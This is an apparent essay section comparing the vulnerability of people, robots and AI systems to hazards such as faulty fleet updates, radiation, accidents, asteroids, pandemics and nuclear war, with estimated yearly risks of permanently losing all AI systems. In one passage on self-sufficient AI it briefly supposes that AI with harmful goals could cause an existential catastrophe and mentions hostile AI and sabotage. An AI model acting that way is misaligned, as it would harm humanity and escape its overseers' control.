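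A fleet of robots can fail all at once if every robot depends on the same thing and has no backup that would last until it returned. During the San Francisco power cut, the robotaxis depended on a small group of remote workers and the network that connected them. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which warns that hundreds of frozen taxis could block roads after an earthquake or flood. Robots can also block one another. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology law, notes that some stalled taxis were blocking others, so a remote worker might not have been able to clear the jam by dealing with each car separately.

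Charging can fail in the same way. Waymo's depots lost power that afternoon, and the company began to call cars back at about 3 p.m. If a fleet of robots with five-hour batteries lost all its chargers, every robot would stop within five hours, and half would stop within two and a half if their charge levels were evenly spread when the power failed. A generator at the depot would help, but spare robots would help only if their batteries were charged.

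Software updates reach every robot in a fleet by design. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there no longer need to ask remote assistants for confirmation at traffic lights that are out, as one of its managers explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This removes a bottleneck, but the cars now all rely on the same instruction, and if it were wrong they could all make the same mistake.

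A faulty update could do more lasting damage to robots than the CrowdStrike update did to computers. Engineers could restore the computers by deleting a file. If an update disabled the brakes of moving vehicles, removing it would not repair those that had crashed. Staged releases, which CrowdStrike now uses, would limit the damage only if the fault appeared before most vehicles had the update.

A fleet's average losses hardly show whether its robots share a weakness. If each of 1,000 robots has an independent 5% chance of destruction a year, the expected loss is about 50 robots a year, and the chance of losing all of them is practically zero. If there is also a 0.1% yearly chance that an update wrecks the whole fleet, the expected loss rises only to about 51, but the chance of losing every robot in a given year rises to 1 in 1,000. An owner who looked only at past repair bills would probably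 not notice this risk until such an update arrived.

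## How the same sudden dangers affect people and machines

Some sudden dangers could harm only machines or only people, such as a faulty software update that disables a thousand robots overnight or a virus that kills their owners. The severity of a disaster also depends on whether it strikes a person, a single robot, an AI whose weights and backups are all in one data centre, or a model with copies on several continents.

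### What people and machines can withstand

People are much more sensitive to radiation than chips are. According to *Acute Radiation Syndrome*, a brochure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, mild symptoms can begin at an absorbed dose of 0.3 grays (Gy). A sudden dose of 2.5 to 5 Gy kills about half of people within 60 days, and about 10 Gy kills everyone. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) exposed one of Google's AI chips to a proton beam to test whether it could work in orbit. Its memory began to behave irregularly after 20 Gy, but the accumulated dose had caused no permanent failure by 150 Gy, the highest dose tested.

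Chips make mistakes at doses too small to make a person ill. The Google chip produced a wrong result without warning about once per 0.17 Gy, and its host computer crashed or restarted about once per 2 Gy. A dose of 5 Gy, which could easily kill a person, would cause around 30 silent errors and two crashes, and the machine could normally restart after each crash. However, *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) points out that a single particle can trigger a fault called latch-up, which may let through enough current to destroy the chip.

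Radiation in Unit 2 at Fukushima reached about 650 sieverts an hour. At that rate, a person would receive 5 Gy in less than half a minute (for gamma rays, one sievert equals one gray), and the Google chip would reach the highest dose in the test after 14 minutes. The robot's camera lasted about two hours.

The table gives rough limits for other conditions, for a healthy adult and an ordinary server.

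| Condition | Person | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Several hours in fully humid air at 35°C can kill | Needs intake air below about 35°C; chips slow down or stop at around 90 to 100°C |
| Cold | The heart may stop once the body cools to about 28°C | Ordinary chips work down to about 0°C, rugged ones to −40°C |
| No air | Unconscious in about 15 seconds, dead within minutes | Needs no oxygen, but an air-cooled machine soon overheats |
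| Electromagnetic pulse of 50,000 volts per metre | No known direct injury | Can damage unprotected electronics |
| Steady magnetic field of 3 tesla, as in a hospital scanner | Safe for most people | Would erase a magnetic tape |
| No supplies | About three days without water, weeks without food | About 5 minutes on batteries, then often 12 hours or more on stored fuel |

People can go without supplies for longer than a data centre can, but a server left without power for a year will usually start again. Robots are often more fragile than the chips inside them. For example, most lithium-ion batteries can't safely charge below 0°C, so a robot may stop in cold that its chips would survive.

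A lack of air makes computers harder to cool, because in a vacuum they can lose heat only by radiating it. A surface at 60°C radiates at most about 700 watts per square metre, and an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can draw about 700 watts, so each chip needs roughly a square metre of radiator. *Space-CIM* (2026) reports that an H100 has already trained a small language model in orbit.

### How human death rates rise with age

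A life table shows what would happen to 100,000 people if the death rates of a single year applied throughout their lives. In *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), the chance of dying within a year is lowest at age 10, at 1 in 10,200, and rises to 1 in 788 at age 30 and 1 in 7 at age 90. Life expectancy at birth is 79.0 years.

With a constant hazard rate of 1/79 a year, the average lifespan would be the same, but 22% of people would die before they turned 20 and 8% would live to 200. In the life table, only 1% die before 20 and about 2% reach 100.

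The actuary Benjamin Gompertz found in 1825 that adult death rates rise exponentially. If m(t) is the death rate at age t,

m(t) = α × e^(βt).

*A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits this formula to American men between 2010 and 2019 and finds α of about 0.000058 and β of about 0.085 a year. The death rate therefore doubles every ln(2)/0.085 years, or about eight years, which agrees with the figure in *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*. The formula works well from about age 40. After about age 80, recorded rates rise more slowly than it predicts, although bad data may explain some of the difference.

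Gompertz suggested that people die from two causes, chance and a growing inability to withstand destruction. As *Deciphering death* explains, a later version of the formula, usually credited to the actuary William Makeham, adds a constant γ for deaths that have nothing to do with age:

m(t) = γ + α × e^(βt).

If people stopped ageing and never fell ill, only γ would remain, and their expected lifetime would be 1/γ.

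### How long people would live if only accidents killed them

A life table doesn't separate accidents from disease, so the accident rate has to come from death certificates. CDC's *Accidents or Unintentional Injuries* counts 197,449 accidental deaths in the United States in 2024, or 58.1 per 100,000 people. If people died only from accidents, at that rate, they would live 100,000/58.1 years on average, or about 1,720 years. Half would be dead after 1,190 years, and one in a hundred would live more than 7,900.

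Dickinson (2007), in *If You Never Aged, How Long Would You Live?*, got almost the same answer, 1,743 years, from older data. For someone who kept the accident risk of a 9-year-old, Dickinson gives 10,000 years. This is probably too low, because it implies a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, which is close to a 9-year-old's chance of dying from any cause, not just accidents, in the 2024 life table.

The risk of accidental death depends more on age than Makeham's constant implies. Zehner and Garnett (2026), in *Leading Mechanisms of Unintentional Injury Death Among Youth Ages 10–19 Years*, find that the rate of accidental death is five times higher at ages 15 to 19 than at 10 to 14, mostly because of road deaths. The National Safety Council's *Age and Cause* shows that deaths from poisoning, largely opioid overdoses, peak at age 43, and that deaths from falls climb steeply from about 67. A person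 who never grew frail would probably survive most of those falls.

Gizmodo reports a much longer average, 8,938 years, from a simulation by the website Polstats that included car crashes, drownings, fires and homicides. The article's numbers seem inconsistent. It gives risks of 0.011% for car crashes and 0.0035% for assaults with firearms. If these are yearly risks, as their size suggests, those two causes alone would bring the average down to about 6,900 years.

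| Deaths counted | Deaths per 100,000 people a year | Average lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, all ages | 58.1 | 1,720 years |
| All accidents except poisoning and falls | 21.6 | 4,630 years |
| All accidents, at the rate for ages 15 to 19 | 18.9 | 5,290 years |
| Road accidents only | 12.1 | 8,260 years |
| All accidents, at the rate for ages 10 to 14 | 3.8 | 26,300 years |

The rate also changes from year to year. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives a provisional count of 184,265 accidental deaths for 2025. With an unchanged population, that would raise the average to about 1,840 years, but the final count will probably be higher because reports of accidental deaths arrive late.

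### Hardware that ages and software that moves

Computer hardware has a much shorter life than people do. If 9% of GPUs fail each year, as the Titan replacements suggest, a GPU would last about 11 years on average. Hardware also tends to fail more often as its parts wear out, much as people's death rate rises with age.

Software can escape this because its owner can copy it to new machines every five years and never has to rely on old ones. A person who could swap bodies every five years, staying between 25 and 30, would face a death rate of about 0.1% a year and live for about 960 years on average.

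Every move brings its own risk of losing the model. At the 1% risk per move in the earlier example, a model would last about 500 years, less than a third as long as a person who could die only in accidents. For the model to last as long as that person, its owner would have to keep the risk below 0.3% per move. This should be easy, since the owner can keep the old copy until the new one has passed its tests.

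Few models would benefit from such care, because owners currently withdraw most models from public use within about four years, often before the hardware wears out.

### Asteroids and large eruptions

An asteroid or eruption destroys everything nearby, living or not, but farther away the worst damage comes from dust that blocks the sun. Finnveden and colleagues note that even the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, the largest to hit the Earth in the past 100 million years, affected the world mainly through the atmosphere. A much larger asteroid could melt the Earth's surface and destroy every machine on the planet, but such impacts are far rarer.

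The numbers support their claim that an AI civilisation could run on stored energy until the dust cleared, at least for a small population. A server with eight GPUs draws about 10 kilowatts, or some 260 megawatt-hours over three years. A diesel generator would need around 66,000 litres of fuel to supply that, which would fit in two large road tankers. A 100-megawatt data centre would need 10,000 times as much fuel, about two supertankers full. Most AI systems would therefore have to stop, but a few could run until the sky cleared and then restart the rest.

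Nuclear power would support many more. Reactors typically refuel every 18 to 24 months, so an AI civilisation would have to store extra fuel beforehand, but a large reactor needs only about 20 tonnes a year. Volcanic ash might cause more trouble than darkness, since it clogs air filters and, when wet, conducts electricity across insulators. Robots would have to keep cleaning it off.

A global famine would also threaten today's AI systems, because the people who run their power stations need to eat. If harvests failed worldwide for three years, governments would probably divert electricity from AI systems to heat homes and grow food under lamps. Fuel deliveries would become unreliable, and workers would leave their jobs to look for food.

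If a famine killed 90% of humanity, around 800 million people would survive. That is more than enough for today's AI systems if Cotra is right in guessing that they need tens of millions. The main problem might be rebuilding a chip industry before the stored copies became unreadable, which would also take trade, security and the right skills. Some early humans seem to have survived the Toba eruption, and people could survive a disaster of this kind by farming and fishing, even if every AI system was lost for good.

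The very large asteroid impacts and eruptions whose rates appear earlier are rare, and humanity and its machines would probably survive most of them.

### Pandemics

A pandemic is the clearest case in which a self-sufficient AI would be safer than humanity, because it would keep running even if every human died. Finnveden and colleagues expect future technology to make pandemics easier to control, which would make people safer too.

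An AI that depends on people could be more vulnerable to a pandemic than humanity is. In Scientific American, Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and says that even a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But if 30 million people maintain AI systems today and the pathogen struck at random, only about 3,000 of them would survive, far too few to keep the systems running.

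Vermeer expects isolated communities to be the hardest for a pathogen to reach. Remote islands and villages rarely have a chip factory or a large data centre, so the likely survivors are among the people least likely to know how to restart one.

Milder pandemics do much less damage. Covid-19 killed millions of people and disrupted the supply of chips, but data centres kept running. A worse pandemic that kept power workers at home would probably only interrupt the data centres' operation.

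### Comparing a person, a robot and two AI systems

The next table shows the most likely result for a person or machine in the affected area. If a model has copies on several continents, most of them would be outside that area.

| Hazard | Yearly rate of the event | Person | Robot | AI in one data centre | Model copied across continents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday accident | 0.058% for a person, about 10% for a Mars rover; no usable estimate for a data centre | Permanent loss | Permanent loss of the body | Interruption | Little effect |
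| Retirement by the owner | Near zero in the first year, then very high | Little effect | Interruption | Interruption | Interruption |
| Faulty or hostile software | No usable estimate | Little effect | Interruption | Interruption or permanent loss | Interruption or permanent loss |
| Solar storm like that of 1859 | 0.09–1.3% | Little effect | Interruption | Interruption | Little effect |
| Conventional attack on a data centre | Below 0.2% per site in 2026 | Permanent loss | Permanent loss of the body | Interruption or permanent loss | Little effect |
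| Nuclear war with at least 10 million deaths | 0.05–0.22% | Permanent loss | Permanent loss of the body | Permanent loss | Interruption |
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 0.0002% | Permanent loss | Permanent loss of the body | Permanent loss | Interruption |
| Eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres | 0.0001–0.006% | Permanent loss | Permanent loss of the body | Permanent loss | Interruption |
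| Pandemic that kills most people | No usable estimate | Permanent loss | Interruption | Interruption | Interruption |
| Replicators that eat living matter and plastics | No usable estimate | Permanent loss | Permanent loss of the body | Permanent loss | Permanent loss |

The copied model is safest from dangers confined to one place and most vulnerable to bad software. People are almost immune to bad software because no one controls all their bodies the way an administrator can control every copy of a model.

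An AI that runs in only one data centre has little advantage over a person when something destroys the building. It does better than a person when its supplies fail, because it can stay switched off until they return. Judging by the rovers, a robot has the shortest life of the four, though a backup can save most of its memory.

### Comparing humanity with all AI systems

One person is much easier to destroy than a widely copied model, but humanity is probably harder to destroy than all of today's AI systems together. This is because a few thousand people with simple tools can feed themselves and have children, while AI systems need tens of millions of people, a power grid and a chip industry to replace even one worn-out machine.

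Human extinction would also end today's AI systems, but a collapse of industry could end them permanently while leaving many people alive. In any given year, today's AI systems are therefore probably more likely to be permanently lost than humanity is to go extinct.

The order could reverse again if AI became self-sufficient. Besides pandemics, Vermeer describes a release of a few hundred million tonnes of powerful greenhouse gases, which could make the whole planet too hot for people. Machines could probably keep running with larger cooling systems. McAleese cites Ord's estimate of about a 10% chance that AI with harmful goals will cause an existential catastrophe this century, 1,000 times Ord's figure for all natural risks. A self-sufficient AI could survive such a catastrophe, or even cause it.

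### Adding up the rates

Adding the estimates from earlier sections gives a partial total for the risk of permanently losing all AI systems. Extra copies can't reduce this total, because it counts only common-cause events.

For AI that depends on people, the lowest figure for natural disasters other than solar storms is Ord's estimate for humanity, 1 in 1,000,000 a year. The highest is based on the highest published eruption rate and the assumption that every asteroid of at least 1 km and every eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres would end AI for good. For nuclear war, the lowest figure is the superforecasters' estimate for human extinction. The highest is the experts' estimate for a war that kills a tenth of humanity, on the assumption that no AI system would ever recover from one. The solar storm figures are again based on an invented number, that one in 1,000 large storms leads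 to a permanent collapse.

A self-sufficient AI should survive natural disasters at least as well as humanity, so Ord's figure for humanity is the maximum for the AI. Its risk from nuclear war could be zero if it had no rivals, as in the scenario Finnveden and colleagues imagine, where one institution is dominant. If it shared the world with armed states, a large war might still destroy it.

| Cause of permanent loss | AI that depends on people, per year | Self-sufficient AI, per year |
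|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, eruptions and similar disasters | 0.0001–0.0061% | 0–0.0001% |
| Nuclear war | 0.001–0.11% | 0–0.11% |
| Solar storms, with the invented 1 in 1,000 | 0.00009–0.0013% | 0.00009–0.0013% |
| Pandemics | No usable estimate | Little effect |
| Owners, sabotage and hostile AI | No usable estimate | No usable estimate |
| Self-replicating machines | No usable estimate | No usable estimate |
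| **Total of the rates given** | **0.0012–0.12%** | **0.00009–0.11%** |
| Expected lifetime at that total | 850 to 84,000 years | 900 to 1.1 million years |

Nuclear war accounts for 84% of the lowest estimate of the total yearly risk to AI that depends on people, and 94% of the highest. The highest estimate is about 100 times the lowest, almost entirely because nobody knows how often a nuclear war would lead to a permanent collapse. At the highest estimate, 0.12% a year, AI systems would have an 89% chance of lasting a century. That rate is close to the death rate of a 30-year-old American.

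For self-sufficient AI, the total varies by a factor of more than 1,000. War again makes up nearly all of the highest figure, but the lowest includes only solar storms, so it depends entirely on the invented number. The true number could be higher for a self-sufficient AI than for today's systems. If a storm stopped every machine after humans had died out, nobody could restart them, so a blackout that people would have repaired in a week would be permanent. If one large storm in ten ended AI, storms alone could contribute up to 0.13% a year, more than nuclear war.

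The risks left blank in the table could matter more than those with figures. If pandemics, sabotage and hostile AI together added a risk of 0.1% a year, the lowest total for AI that depends on people would rise about 85-fold, while the highest would rise less than twofold. The 80-year record of electronic computers can't rule out a larger addition, since its upper bound of 3.75% a year is about 30 times the highest total in the table.
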